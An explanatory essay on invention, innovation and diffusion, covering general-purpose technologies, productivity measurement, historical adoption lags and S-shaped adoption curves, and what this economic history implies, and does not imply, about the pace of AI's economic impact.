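# Invention, Innovation and Diffusion: General-Purpose Technologies and the Pace of AI's Economic Impact

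## What invention, innovation, diffusion and general-purpose technology mean

Economists commonly divide technical change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention is making a new technique work, innovation is putting it to commercial use, and diffusion is its adoption by other people and firms. With steam engines, electricity and computers, decades passed between the first working devices and a visible rise in national output per hour of work. Economists call these general-purpose technologies, and many now put artificial intelligence (AI) in the same class. They disagree about whether AI will also need decades. Some expect firms to reorganise around it about as slowly as they did around the electric motor, while others expect AI to do part of the reorganising itself. The two groups can easily misunderstand each other if they use "innovation" to mean a new model, a new product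 and widespread use alike.

### One machine through the stages

Invention is the creation of a new technique or device that works, and innovation is its first commercial use. For example, an engineer who builds a working dough-kneading machine in a workshop has made an invention. It becomes an innovation when a manufacturer redesigns it so that a baker can clean it, finds a supplier for the motor and sells the first one to a bakery. An innovation can be a process as well as a product, so a baker who built the machine for his own shop and sold only bread would also have innovated.

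Adoption is the decision of one person, firm or country to use a technology, and each bakery makes that decision in its own time. Diffusion is the spread of adoption and use among all the bakeries that could have such a machine. If the first machine in Portugal starts kneading fifteen years after the engineer's did, Portugal's adoption lag is fifteen years. Intensity of use is economists' term for how much adopters use a technology. A count of adopters can mislead because a bakery that kneads one batch a week by machine counts the same as one that runs its machine all day.

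In AI, a new training method or a new model capability is an invention. The first product or business process built on it is the innovation, and a law firm that decides to use the product adopts it.

Definitions of invention differ on when it occurs. Fagerberg (2003), in *Innovation*, a guide to the research literature, counts the first occurrence of an idea as the invention, even if nobody can build it yet. He gives the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who reportedly had advanced ideas for an aeroplane but lacked the materials, the production skills and above all an engine. The aeroplane took some four centuries to reach the market if its invention is dated to Leonardo's idea, but a few years if it is dated to the first machine that flew.

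### The inventor and the entrepreneur

The distinction between invention and innovation comes mostly from the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (Schumpeter, 1934; first published in German in 1911), he separated the inventor from the entrepreneur, who puts something new into practice. "As long as they are not carried into practice, inventions are economically irrelevant," he wrote. He argued that inventing and carrying inventions into practice take different aptitudes, and that one person does both only by coincidence.

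This reflected Schumpeter's view that new possibilities are always abundant, and often known to everyone who reads, while people who act on them are rare. Many people under Louis XVI, he remarked, could see how to save the old regime in France, but nobody was in a position to do it. Anyone who leaves routine loses the familiar facts and rules that guide everyday business. He can still estimate from experience, but some things he can only guess. His own habits pull him back, even when the task is not objectively hard. The trades that the novelty threatens, the partners whose cooperation he needs, and the customers also resist. The engineer in the workshop has none of these troubles, but the maker of the kneading machine has to guess how many bakeries will buy it and may face journeymen who refuse to work beside it.

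Fagerberg points out that a firm may need production skills and facilities, market knowledge, a distribution system and money to turn an invention into an innovation, while a university laboratory can invent without any of these.

The distinction is sound, but accepting it does not require accepting everything Schumpeter built on it. Possibilities are not always at hand, since no entrepreneur, however forceful, could have sold Leonardo's aeroplane before the engine existed. Some of Schumpeter's contemporaries also doubted that the entrepreneur's act is the main event in technical change. *On Geniuses and Heroes* (Ballandonne, 2017) describes his exchange with Seabury Gilfillan, an American sociologist who did not separate invention from innovation and thought that important inventions grow by small additions, much as organisms evolve. Gilfillan compiled a list for Schumpeter of 500 socially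 important inventions since 1782. The list was never published, and Gilfillan later suggested that this might have been because it did not support Schumpeter's theory of the business cycle.

Schumpeter used "innovation" more broadly than later economists usually do. He included new markets, new sources of supply and new ways to organise a business, and he noted that an innovation does not have to be based on an invention. Measuring the time from a technique's creation to its use requires the narrower sense, the first commercial use of an invention.

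### Where the three-part scheme came from

Schumpeter wrote less about the spread of innovations. He argued that once a pioneer has succeeded, many of the obstacles disappear and people with less talent for the task can follow. Their success makes it easier for still more to do so, until the innovation is familiar. Existing businesses "grasp it with varying rapidity and completeness, first a few, then continually more". This is close to a description of diffusion, but the followers in the passage are rival producers, whose competition eliminates the pioneer's profit. Schumpeter needed them to explain booms and depressions. Because entrepreneurs come in swarms, their products reach the market at about the same time and prices fall. He was not trying to explain how a technique spreads among its possible users or why some of them wait.

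Later economists credited Schumpeter with the full sequence of invention, innovation and diffusion. The British economist Christopher Freeman wrote of a "Schumpeterian concept" of diffusion, and Paul Stoneman of a "Schumpeterian trilogy". Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, collects such attributions and rejects them. According to Godin, Schumpeter used the word "diffusion" only once, and his own sequence ran from innovation to imitation to effects on the economy, leaving out invention. The earliest work in which Godin finds the three terms together is a 1951 paper by the economist Yale Brozen, "Invention, Innovation, and Imitation". "Imitation" was then a common word for diffusion, a usage that Godin (2008), in *Innovation*, traces from French sociology in the 1890s to the economics of the 1980s.

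Two other economists made the scheme measurable. In 1953, W. Rupert Maclaurin added diffusion to his own sequence and proposed statistics for every step, including patents for invention and growth curves for acceptance. Godin reports that Edwin Mansfield's 1968 version became the convention. Mansfield distinguished a firm's use of a new technique from its later replacement of old equipment, which is roughly the difference between adoption and intensity of use.

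The pairing of invention with diffusion is older and comes from anthropology. Late nineteenth-century anthropologists asked why peoples who lived far apart had similar tools, customs and folk tales. One camp held that human minds work alike everywhere, so each society invents the same things for itself. Franz Boas and others held that most things spread by contact, and the anatomist G. E. Smith even argued that civilisation came from Egypt alone. In the 1920s some American anthropologists settled the dispute by treating invention and diffusion as successive stages. Clark Wissler put invention first and diffusion second in 1923. R. B. Dixon added discovery before both in 1928, and observed that a novelty nobody else adopts remains a personal eccentricity.

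Godin leaves open whether the economists took the sequence from the anthropologists, whom nearly all of them failed to cite, or arrived at it independently. His case that Schumpeter did not originate it is still strong, although Schumpeter's idea of imitation by ever more firms is close enough to diffusion to explain the mistake. The three-stage sequence also obscures changes made during diffusion. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski had already insisted that a society always readapts what it borrows, and critics of the sequence have since objected that inventors keep changing a machine while it spreads.

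### Technologies with many uses

The kneading machine will never leave the bakery. The electric motor inside it also drives lathes, lifts and pumps. In a paper that circulated from 1992 and came out in a journal in 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the name "general-purpose technology" to techniques with three properties:

- many sectors of the economy use them;
- they keep improving;
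- they prompt further innovation in the sectors that use them.

Better motors make it worth designing new machines, and new machines make it worth improving motors, though each side may wait for the other to move. (The usual abbreviation, GPT, is also the name of a family of AI models.)

Sources disagree about how many technologies qualify as general-purpose. The examples in the US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) include the factory system, chemical engineering and the Internet, as well as steam and electricity. Stricter scholars accept only two or three since the Industrial Revolution.

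Electricity qualifies as a general-purpose technology on any list of criteria. Factories, farms, offices and homes all use it, and engineers kept improving generators and motors for decades. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey point out in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that it also helped make the electronic computer possible, which in turn made the Internet possible. They use a longer list of six characteristics, and one of the additions is the demanding requirement that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes. Electricity meets it because most electrical equipment can't run on any other source of power.

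The railway is harder to classify. Its only use is moving people and goods overland, but almost every sector had goods to move, locomotives and track improved for a century, and lines of business such as mail-order retailing and the long-distance trade in fresh meat grew up around it. Bekar and colleagues therefore count it as a general-purpose technology, along with the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship, arguing that a single use can serve the whole economy. This fits poorly with their own rule about substitutes, because canals, rivers and coastal shipping could have carried much of the same freight.

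AI clearly meets the test of improvement, because the models of 2026 do many things that those of 2023 could not. It also has a very wide range of possible uses. One language model can draft a letter, translate it, write software and explain a tax rule. Surveys have to measure how many firms in how many sectors actually use it. The evidence on further innovation is more mixed. Software companies have built new products on top of language models, and biologists plan experiments with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but much other use still seems to consist of doing familiar tasks faster. AI does not currently meet the stricter rule about substitutes, because most offices that lost their language models tomorrow would keep working, only more slowly.

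So AI has the three original properties, though the third less clearly than the others, and does not yet have all six on the longer list. This is common for a young technology. Bekar and colleagues say the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but that nobody can name the year it became one.

This invites the objection that economists apply the label with hindsight. Everyone agrees about steam and electricity because their effects are already known, and a category made up of past successes is little help in judging a new technology. Bekar and colleagues quote a related doubt from the economic historian Alexander Field, who questions why generality should be singled out when the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and small effects.

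Bekar and colleagues respond by defining general-purpose technologies by their characteristics and how they combine with other technologies, rather than by their effect on economic growth. This definition excludes the pen, which has many close substitutes, and the cotton gin can be very important without qualifying. Some of the characteristics can also be checked early. In the 1990s, people saw that biotechnology and nanotechnology had the potential to become general-purpose technologies. Bekar and colleagues grant, however, that the computer and the Internet came as a surprise, and that hydrogen fuel cells have the potential but have never become efficient enough to spread.

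The reply removes the circularity, but identifying a general-purpose technology still requires some hindsight. One of the six characteristics is that the technology's applications transform the economy, and often politics and society too, which nobody can verify beforehand. An early observer can identify a candidate, and AI is a strong one. Classifying a technology as general-purpose also doesn't establish how large its economic effect will be or when it will occur. Bekar and colleagues note that a slowdown or a surge in growth inevitably follows a new general-purpose technology only in the early formal models, and that growth can continue without either in the later ones.

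### Two measures of productivity

To find the effect, economists measure productivity in two ways. The first, labour productivity, is output divided by hours of work. Suppose a bakery makes 1,000 loaves with 100 hours of work, or ten an hour. After it buys the kneading machine, the same hours yield 1,120 loaves, so labour productivity has risen by 12%, to 11.2 loaves an hour. For a whole country, statisticians add up the value of everything produced, correct it for inflation and divide by all the hours worked. Over the long run, average pay per hour cannot rise much faster than labour productivity.

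Part of that 12%, however, the bakery simply paid for, by putting more equipment beside each worker. Total factor productivity leaves this part out: it is the output growth that measured growth in labour and capital does not explain. To calculate it, economists weight the growth of each input by its share of costs. Say that the machine raised the bakery's capital (its equipment and buildings) by 15%, and that capital accounts for a third of costs and wages for two thirds, ignoring the flour. Then:

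growth in total factor productivity = 12% − (1/3 × 15%) − (2/3 × 0%) = 7%

Bekar and colleagues observe that growth economists usually estimate technology's contribution as this kind of remainder. The estimate is rough because a better manager or a statistical error can also raise the remainder, and because the remainder leaves out some technology. For example, the five percentage points that the formula assigns to capital came from a machine that did not exist a few years earlier.

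If the bakers spend their first month learning to use the machine and moving the ovens to make room for it, they work their normal hours but bake less bread. Measured total factor productivity falls, even though the bakery is gaining skills and a layout that will serve it for years. Statisticians count the machine as an investment but mostly leave out the learning.

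## How long past technologies took to reach the market and each country

A country benefits from an invention only after two delays, one before the invention reaches the market and another before the country adopts it. Economists have measured the first delay mainly from the histories of single inventions, and the second from national statistics that go back two centuries. Both measurements depend on the starting date, which is hard to choose for a new way of refining oil and much harder for electricity or AI.

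### From invention to first sale

Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, traced the origins of nine processes for cracking, which splits the heavy molecules in crude oil into lighter ones that make good petrol. For each process he looked for the one or two inventions that had first revealed the general idea, and counted the years from there to the first commercial plant. He gives a mean of 12.8 years for the nine processes, or 11.0 years if each of eleven inventions counts separately. (The intervals he printed average slightly less, at 12.1 and 10.5 years.)

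He then collected 35 products and processes from other industries, from the spinning jenny to nylon. For these, he dated the invention from the earliest conception of the product in substantially its commercial form, and the innovation from its first commercial application or sale. The mean interval between the two was 13.6 years, but a few very slow cases account for much of it. The fluorescent lamp took 79 years, the gyrocompass 56 and the mechanical cotton picker 53. The median was eight years, and 22 of the 35 took ten years or less, including the refrigerant Freon, which took one.

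Bringing an invention to market involves many steps, such as raising money, acquiring a plant, hiring workers and finding customers. Enos theorized that if each step takes a random length of time, independent of the others, the total times should form a bell curve around their average. The times for the 35 products did not follow this pattern. Their standard deviation, which measures spread around the mean, was 16.3 years, larger than the mean, so the average is a poor guide to how long any one invention will take.

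He noticed that the interval seemed shorter when inventors tried to bring the product to market themselves than when they merely revealed the concept. This bears on Schumpeter's view that inventing a product and bringing it to market call for different aptitudes, but the sample is too small and mixed to settle anything.

Enos's averages cover only successful inventions, since an invention that never reaches the market has no interval to measure. They therefore don't give the expected wait for a new invention, which may never reach the market. The dates are also uncertain. Enos called his selection of inventions "quite arbitrary, and the accuracy of the data questionable".

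The cracking processes show why he was so cautious. Standard Oil of Indiana began to run the Burton process in 1913, and the time from invention to use can reasonably be counted from either of two events. It is 24 years if counted from when two British chemists, Dewar and Redwood, patented cracking under pressure, but only three if counted from when the refinery manager William Burton and his assistant worked out which part of the crude oil to crack and how to build the apparatus.

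Enos counts 13 years for the Tube and Tank process, starting from the patent applications that the chemist Carleton Ellis filed in 1909. But Standard Oil of New Jersey bought those patents to protect a process it had already largely developed. If its engineers did not start from Ellis's idea, the 13 years do not measure how long an invention took to develop.

### Electricity, computers and AI

A historian dating the market arrival of a technology as broad as electricity has to choose among many first plants, products and customers, which makes the date harder to fix than that of a refinery process, which has a first plant.

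*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares how quickly people took up different technologies when those technologies were the same age. It identifies three events in the history of each: a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. For electricity, the breakthrough is Edison's lamp of 1879 and his Pearl Street power station of 1882, and the first usable product is the Niagara transmission line of 1896. For personal computers, the breakthrough is the microprocessor of 1971, and the first usable products are the Apple II and two rivals in 1977. For AI, the breakthrough is AlexNet, an image-recognition program from November 2012, and the first usable product is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019.

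On these dates, electricity took 14 years to get from breakthrough to product, and computers and AI took about six years each. The mass standard then came about four years after the first product. For computers it was the IBM PC of 1981, and for AI it was ChatGPT in November 2022. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the lag from breakthrough to product has shortened, while the lag from product to standard has stayed the same.

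*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) describes Pearl Street as the first commercial power station. If innovation means the first commercial use of an invention, Pearl Street counts as a product rather than as part of the breakthrough, and electricity took three years to get from Edison's lamp to the market. There is still a case for using Niagara, because a line that carries power over a distance can serve customers whom a local station cannot, and someone interested in factories may care little about early electric lighting. But then the 14 years measure the time to a particular use of electricity, and the comparison needs an equally demanding use for computers and AI.

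AI's dates have the opposite problem. OpenAI published GPT-2 as research and did not sell it, so it was hardly a first commercial use. A date based on adoption by the general public would be the release of ChatGPT, ten years after AlexNet. AlexNet and GPT-2 are also poorly matched, because AlexNet sorted photographs into categories, while GPT-2 wrote text using the transformer, a network design that researchers published between the two dates. The lag would be shorter than six years if it started from the transformer, and a lag that started from AlexNet should end with the first commercial image-recognition service.

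The internet fits poorly with the claim that the lag from breakthrough to first product has shortened. Esposito and Zhang date its first product to the opening of the commercial internet in 1995 but name no breakthrough. Comin and Hobijn date its invention to 1983, when the network adopted TCP/IP, the rules its computers still use to exchange data. The lag between those two dates is 12 years, nearly as long as Esposito and Zhang's figure for electricity a century earlier.

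| Technology | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years | Choice of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Pearl Street, 1882 | Niagara, 1896 | 14 | Esposito and Zhang |
| Electricity | Edison's lamp, 1879 | Niagara, 1896 | 17 | alternative |
| Electricity | Edison's lamp, 1879 | Pearl Street, 1882 | 3 | alternative |
| Personal computer | microprocessor, 1971 | Apple II, 1977 | 6 | Esposito and Zhang |
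| Personal computer | first computer with a microprocessor, 1973 | Apple II, 1977 | 4 | alternative |
| Internet | TCP/IP, 1983 | commercial internet, 1995 | 12 | alternative |
| AI | AlexNet, 2012 | GPT-2, 2019 | 6 | Esposito and Zhang |
| AI | AlexNet, 2012 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 10 | alternative |

The lag falls from 14 years for electricity to six for AI with one set of dates, but rises from three years to ten with another. Starting from the microprocessor is also debatable if the technology is computing as a whole rather than the personal computer, since electronic computers already existed in 1950. All these choices are consistent with the facts, so the comparison can't establish that general-purpose technologies now reach the market faster than before.

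The evidence for a steady four-year gap from product to mass standard is even weaker. It rests on two cases, because Esposito and Zhang give no date for a mass standard for electricity or the internet. The gap also disappears for AI if ChatGPT was the first real product.

The wait was between three and 17 years on every set of dates in the table. Most of Enos's 35 products also fall in or near that range. By historical standards, AI moved from invention to market neither unusually fast nor unusually slowly.

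### Invention after the first sale

The engineer Stephen Kline and the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg explained in a 1986 essay why such dates are hard to establish. They objected to the linear picture in which research leads to invention, then production, then sales. In their view, an innovation keeps changing after it enters the economy, so no single day marks its arrival. Manufacturers and customers find faults, designers change the product, and occasionally a fault requires more research. The version most people end up using can be very different from the one the pioneer sold, and the later changes can be worth more than the original invention.

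The history of cracking supports them. Eugene Houdry, a French inventor, used his own fortune to study catalysts, substances that speed up a chemical reaction. In 1927 he first used one to make petrol from heavy oil, and by 1936 a commercial plant was running. The plant cracked the oil and then burned the carbon off the catalyst in the same vessel, which was inefficient. Engineers at Socony-Mobil, an oil company that had backed Houdry, helped to develop a continuous process with a separate vessel for each job, which began operating in 1944. A chain of buckets moved the catalyst between the vessels. A later version, first installed in 1950, lifted it with gas instead.

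Meanwhile, a group of competitors led by Standard Oil of New Jersey set out to avoid depending on Houdry's patents. They developed their own process, Fluid Catalytic Cracking, and had it in commercial use by 1942. Enos counts 13 years from invention to commercial use, starting from a 1929 patent application, but most of the development work took place between 1938 and 1942. Houdry's commercial success was a large part of the reason for that work, so in this case diffusion, or at least the threat of it, led to invention.

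Enos split technical progress into an "alpha" phase, which ends with the first commercial plant, and a "beta" phase of improvement. In the beta phase, refiners built larger units, borrowed advances from other industries and became more skilled at running the process. Over the 1920s as a whole, they put more effort into improving and enlarging their cracking plants than into developing new processes. Enos judged those improvements as significant as the innovations by almost any standard except originality. He also disliked Schumpeter's word "imitators" for the firms that follow, because it suggests that they contribute less to the technique, which is not necessarily true.

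Edison's lamp, Pearl Street and Niagara were steps in a long series of improvements in electricity, as AlexNet, GPT-2 and ChatGPT were in AI. People who disagree about how long each technology took to reach the market mostly disagree about which improvement made it good enough to count.

Despite this objection, the three stages are still useful for describing one version of a technique in one use. Houdry's first commercial plant came nine years after his laboratory result, and it could not have come first, because a process has to work before anyone can sell it. But the stages are a poor description of successive periods in the life of a whole technology, since refiners were still adopting one process while chemists invented the next. A statement such as "AI took six years to reach the market" therefore has no definite meaning without a specific model and use.

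### How long countries took to adopt

Once a product is on sale somewhere, other countries may take it up within a few years or only after several generations. The largest studies of this delay use a method that the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn developed. Comin and Hobijn (2010), *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. In the 2008 draft, the mean was 47 years and the median was 35.

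A country's adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use there. For most technologies and countries, statistics begin too late to show the date of first use. They record quantities, such as the tonnage of steamships, the kilowatt-hours of electricity or the number of computers. Comin and Hobijn infer the date of adoption from how these quantities grow.

Their reasoning is as follows. A technology is a family of versions that keeps growing, since each year brings a slightly better steamship. A country that has just begun to adopt uses very few versions, so each additional one makes a large proportional difference and use climbs steeply. After fifty years another version adds little and the curve is much flatter. If two countries are alike in income and size, and use is levelling off faster in one of them, the technology must have arrived there more recently.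 In simplified notation, the equation is:

log of use = c + y + b × t + k × [0.3 × ln(t − T) − 0.7 × (y − l)]

Here *t* is the current year, *y* is the logarithm of the country's total output, and *y − l* is the logarithm of its output per person. *T* is the year of adoption, and the adoption lag is *T* minus the year of invention. Only the term ln(*t − T*) makes the curve bend. It rises by about 0.095 between years 10 and 11 after adoption, and by about 0.02 between years 50 and 51. The constant *c* shifts the whole curve up or down, so it reflects how intensively a country uses the technology, regardless of when the country adopted it.

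Comin and Hobijn first estimate the trend, *b*, and the strength of the bend, *k*, from American data, which they consider the most reliable. They then assume that both are the same everywhere and estimate only *c* and *T* for each of the other countries.

For merchant shipping, the estimated lag from the first American steamboat patent in 1788 is 25 years for the United States, 80 for Argentina, 113 for Japan and 171 for Nigeria. These lags reflect how each country's fleet grew, not when its first steamship arrived. The growth of Japan's fleet, for example, looks, on average, like that of a country that started in 1901. The Japanese figure is one of the poorer estimates, because the equation cannot account for the near-total destruction of the fleet in the Second World War.

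Comin and Hobijn had enough data to estimate adoption dates for 1,278 pairs of a country and a technology, but kept only 836 of the estimates. Most of the rest implied that a country had adopted the technology more than ten years before anyone invented it. Wars, decolonisation and statistics that start late can all produce such results. Because the gaps are worst for old technologies in poor countries, Comin and Hobijn suspect that their estimates understate how late poor countries were to adopt technologies.

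The clearest finding is that the lags have shrunk. On average, when one technology was invented ten years later than another, the lag between its invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter. The trend is almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers and cannot have been caused by them. It can't continue indefinitely, since a lag cannot fall below zero.

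A country's lag can also change over time. Japan adopted steamships about as late as Latin America did, but it adopted twentieth-century technologies about as fast as the United States. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore often had longer lags than sub-Saharan Africa for technologies invented before 1950, but nearly matched the rich countries for later ones.

The most recent estimates come from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) applied a later version of the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. They estimated a mean lag of 41 years. They could use 57% of their pairs, a lower share than Comin and Hobijn could. The table gives some of their results, and its last column shows the lag that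 separates the fastest tenth of countries from the rest.

| Technology | Event that starts the clock | Mean lag, years | Fastest tenth, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | steamboat patent, 1788 | 119 | 32 |
| Electricity | Pearl Street, 1882 | 49 | 19 |
| Cars | Daimler's first vehicle, 1885 | 39 | 12 |
| Solar power | silicon cell at Bell Labs, 1954 | 56 | 39 |
| Personal computers | first computer with a microprocessor, 1973 | 14 | 11 |
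| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 | 36 |
| Internet | TCP/IP, 1983 | 6 | 1 |
| 3G mobile network | public launch in Japan, 2001 | 7 | 2 |
| 4G mobile network | commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 | −1 |

(A negative lag is an estimation error, since no country adopted 4G before it existed.)

The second column has the same problem as Pearl Street and Niagara. It counts from a laboratory device or a prototype for solar power and electric cars, but from the first public service for 3G and 4G, which leaves out the years engineers spent turning the technique into a product. The different starting points therefore explain part of the gap between 56 years and two. 4G was also easier to introduce than the first telephone, because operators already had masts, customers and shops.

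The general decline in lags holds even without these cases. Comin and Hobijn's data, which do not include 3G or 4G, already showed it, and Fink and colleagues also find it for technologies invented before 1990. But the very short lags at the end of the series are weak evidence that inventions now reach worldwide use within a couple of years.

### Early arrival and thin use

A country can fall behind by adopting a technology later or by using it less once it arrives. Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated both the adoption lag and the intensity of use for 25 technologies in 132 countries. Over two centuries, poor countries' adoption lags moved closer to those of rich countries, but the gap in intensity of use widened.

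For example, Indonesia was 131 years behind Britain with steam and motor ships, while Vietnam was only 11 years behind the United States with personal computers. But the gap in use that remains after allowing for these different starting dates is larger for computers. Relative to the size of its economy, Britain had about two and a half times as much shipping as Indonesia, and the United States had about five times as many computers as Vietnam.

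Comin and Mestieri Ferrer put the two trends into a model of economic growth. In the model, the income gap between rich and poor countries grew 3.2-fold, compared with an actual increase of about fourfold since 1820. Because the model takes the pattern of adoption as given, it can show how much limited use of technology may have reduced incomes in poor countries, but not why those countries used it so little.

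Fink and colleagues confirm the pattern for technologies invented before 1990. Their main estimate is that developing economies use a technology at 53% of the intensity of advanced ones, or 44% in a regression that separates the two groups. Mobile networks are the exception, with developing economies estimated to match advanced ones in 3G and exceed them in 4G, at 135% of the advanced-economy level. But the mobile figures count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone that can use it, so they do not show that developing economies have caught up in use. A wide gap remains for personal computers and the internet, where the data count machines and users.

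### Why 41 years is not a forecast for AI in the United States

Adding the mean lag of 41 or 45 years to 2012 or 2022 is not a sound way to conclude that AI will arrive in the 2050s or 2060s. There are several reasons, the most obvious being the mix of cases in the mean. In the data of Fink and colleagues, 47% of the technology-country pairs concern technologies invented before 1900, and 77% concern countries outside the group of advanced economies. Each pair counts equally, so steamships in Nigeria carry as much weight as computers in the United States. Comin and Hobijn found that the United States and Britain adopted technologies much faster than the rest of the world, and that lags vary more because of differences between technologies than because of differences between countries.

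The faster recent digital technologies are a better comparison, if one wants a comparison at all. The internet took about one year and the personal computer 11. These figures are far apart, again partly because of the dates chosen for the inventions.

An adoption lag is the time a technology takes to reach a country, and AI has largely reached the United States already. American firms developed the leading language models and sold them at home from the start. The delay abroad was also short. According to Fink and colleagues, the US share of the world's traffic to generative AI services fell from more than 70% at launch to around 25% a month later, and was near 20% after that.

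Nobody can yet estimate a lag for generative AI with this method. Comin and Hobijn required more than ten annual observations for each country, because a bend in the curve takes that long to become visible, and ChatGPT is less than four years old.

The two-year lag for 4G is no better than the 41-year mean as a forecast of how quickly AI will transform the economy, because lags measure when a technology arrives, not how widely it is used. Vietnam got personal computers 11 years after the United States did, and still used far fewer of them for the size of its economy. The same can happen inside a rich country, where a product may be on sale for many years while most of the firms that could use it don't.

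## Why adoption follows an S-shaped curve

The share of firms or households that use a new technology often follows a stretched S when plotted over time. It rises slowly for some years, then steeply, and levels off as the last users adopt the technology. Economists have three main explanations for the slow spread. Many potential users may not know that the technology is worth having, it may not yet be worth having for some of them, or they may expect a better version soon. Governments and forecasters would respond differently to each explanation, but the curve looks much the same in all three cases.

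### Learning from other users

In the contagion model, a technology spreads like an infection, from people who use it to people who don't. Suppose that bakers meet at random and that F is the share of them who already own a kneading machine. When F is close to zero, hardly anyone can recommend the machine. When F is close to one, hardly anyone still needs the recommendation. Meetings between an owner and a non-owner are most common when half the bakers own a machine, and their frequency is proportional to F × (1 − F). The yearly rise in the share of owners is therefore:

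dF/dt = b × F × (1 − F)

The constant *b* shows how quickly such meetings lead to purchases. The solution to the equation is the logistic curve, in which *h* is the year when half the bakers have adopted:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (t − h)))

If *b* is 0.44, for example, the share rises by 0.4 percentage points a year when it is at 1%, by 11 points at 50%, and by 4 points at 90%.

Economists used S-shaped curves in the 1920s and 1930s to describe the growth of whole industries. The American economist Zvi Griliches brought the logistic curve into the economics of diffusion with his study of hybrid corn, seed from crossed lines that yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in each state and district. It summarized each area's history with three numbers: when the spread began, how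 fast it went (*b*), and the share at which it leveled off.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) used profit as the main explanation for differences in when adoption began, how fast it spread and where it levelled off. Hybrids reached 10% of corn acreage in parts of Iowa and Illinois in 1936, but in parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. The South lagged partly because suitable seed arrived later. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, seed companies went first to where they could sell most, and good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s.

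The slope depended on how much farmers stood to gain. A slope of 1 means that an area took four years to go from 12% to 88%. Hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so they added more bushels per acre where yields were already high, and farmers there switched faster. The ceiling, or the share at which adoption leveled off, also varied. Nearly all the corn in the Corn Belt was hybrid by 1959, but in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota the share had settled at 30 to 60%, because the seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land.

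Griliches had chosen the logistic because it fitted and was convenient. Edwin Mansfield gave a reason for it in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), which tested a model of imitation on twelve important techniques in four industries. In the model, the share of remaining firms that adopt a technique in a given period depends on how many already have, how profitable the technique is and how much it costs to install. Metcalfe (2005), in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, explains that the logistic follows from approximating this relationship and dropping the higher-order terms. On average, it took five to ten years for half the firms in an industry to begin using a technique. Profitability and capital cost accounted for about nine tenths of the differences in speed, although twelve techniques is a small sample for such a close fit.

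Neither study observed anyone learning from anyone else. The best evidence for learning is in the Iowa survey data that Griliches reproduced. Almost no farmer switched entirely to hybrid seed in his first year of using it. Most tried it on a small part of their land, and only those who started very late planted a larger share. Farmers who already knew how profitable the seed would be would have had less reason to experiment. The late starters' larger first plantings suggest that they had watched their neighbours' fields.

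### Costs and benefits that differ between users

The contagion model assumes that the technology is worth having for everyone from the start and that only ignorance holds people back. In *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, the economic historian Paul David (2003) doubts this even for hybrid corn. A farmer could know all about hybrid corn and still be right to refuse it. As David points out, the plants needed more fertiliser and water to do their best, the extra nutrients also fed weeds, and a farmer who bought seed every year needed cash in hand after a bad harvest.

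David had developed an alternative in the 1960s, when he studied the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. A reaper saved wages on every acre but cost the same to own whatever the farm's size, so it paid only above a certain acreage. If a reaper cost $20 a year to own and saved 50 cents an acre, the threshold would be 40 acres of grain. If harvest wages rose until it saved 80 cents an acre, the threshold would fall to 25 acres, and farms with between 25 and 40 acres of grain would buy one.

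In David's account of the Midwest before the Civil War, the farms with the most grain adopted the reaper first. Others followed as labour became more expensive relative to the machine, and as Cyrus McCormick improved his original design. At any given time, both the farmers who had a reaper and those who didn't were making the cheaper choice.

The threshold model produces an S because most populations have few very large members, many in the middle and few very small ones. A falling threshold passes through the thin top end first, then the crowded middle, then the thin bottom end. With one particular distribution of sizes, the curve is exactly logistic. Let *m* be the median farm size, and let the share of farms larger than *z* be:

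1 / (1 + (z/m)^g)

A higher *g* means that farms are more alike. If the threshold starts at *z₀* and falls at a constant rate *λ*, its value after *t* years is z₀ × e^(−λt). Putting this in place of *z* gives the share of adopters:

1 / (1 + (z₀/m)^g × e^(−gλt))

This is the logistic curve again, with *b* = g × λ. Here *b* depends on how fast the threshold falls and how similar the farms are, rather than on meetings between users and non-users as in the contagion model. David stresses that we cannot infer from *b* how profitable the machine is.

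Differences in size between users can greatly affect how long adoption takes. Adoption rises from 10% to 90% as the threshold falls from the size of a farm bigger than 90% of the others to the size of one bigger than only 10%. If the larger farm is 40 times the size of the smaller one and the threshold falls at a continuous rate of 15% a year, this takes about 25 years. If it is only four times the size, it takes about nine.

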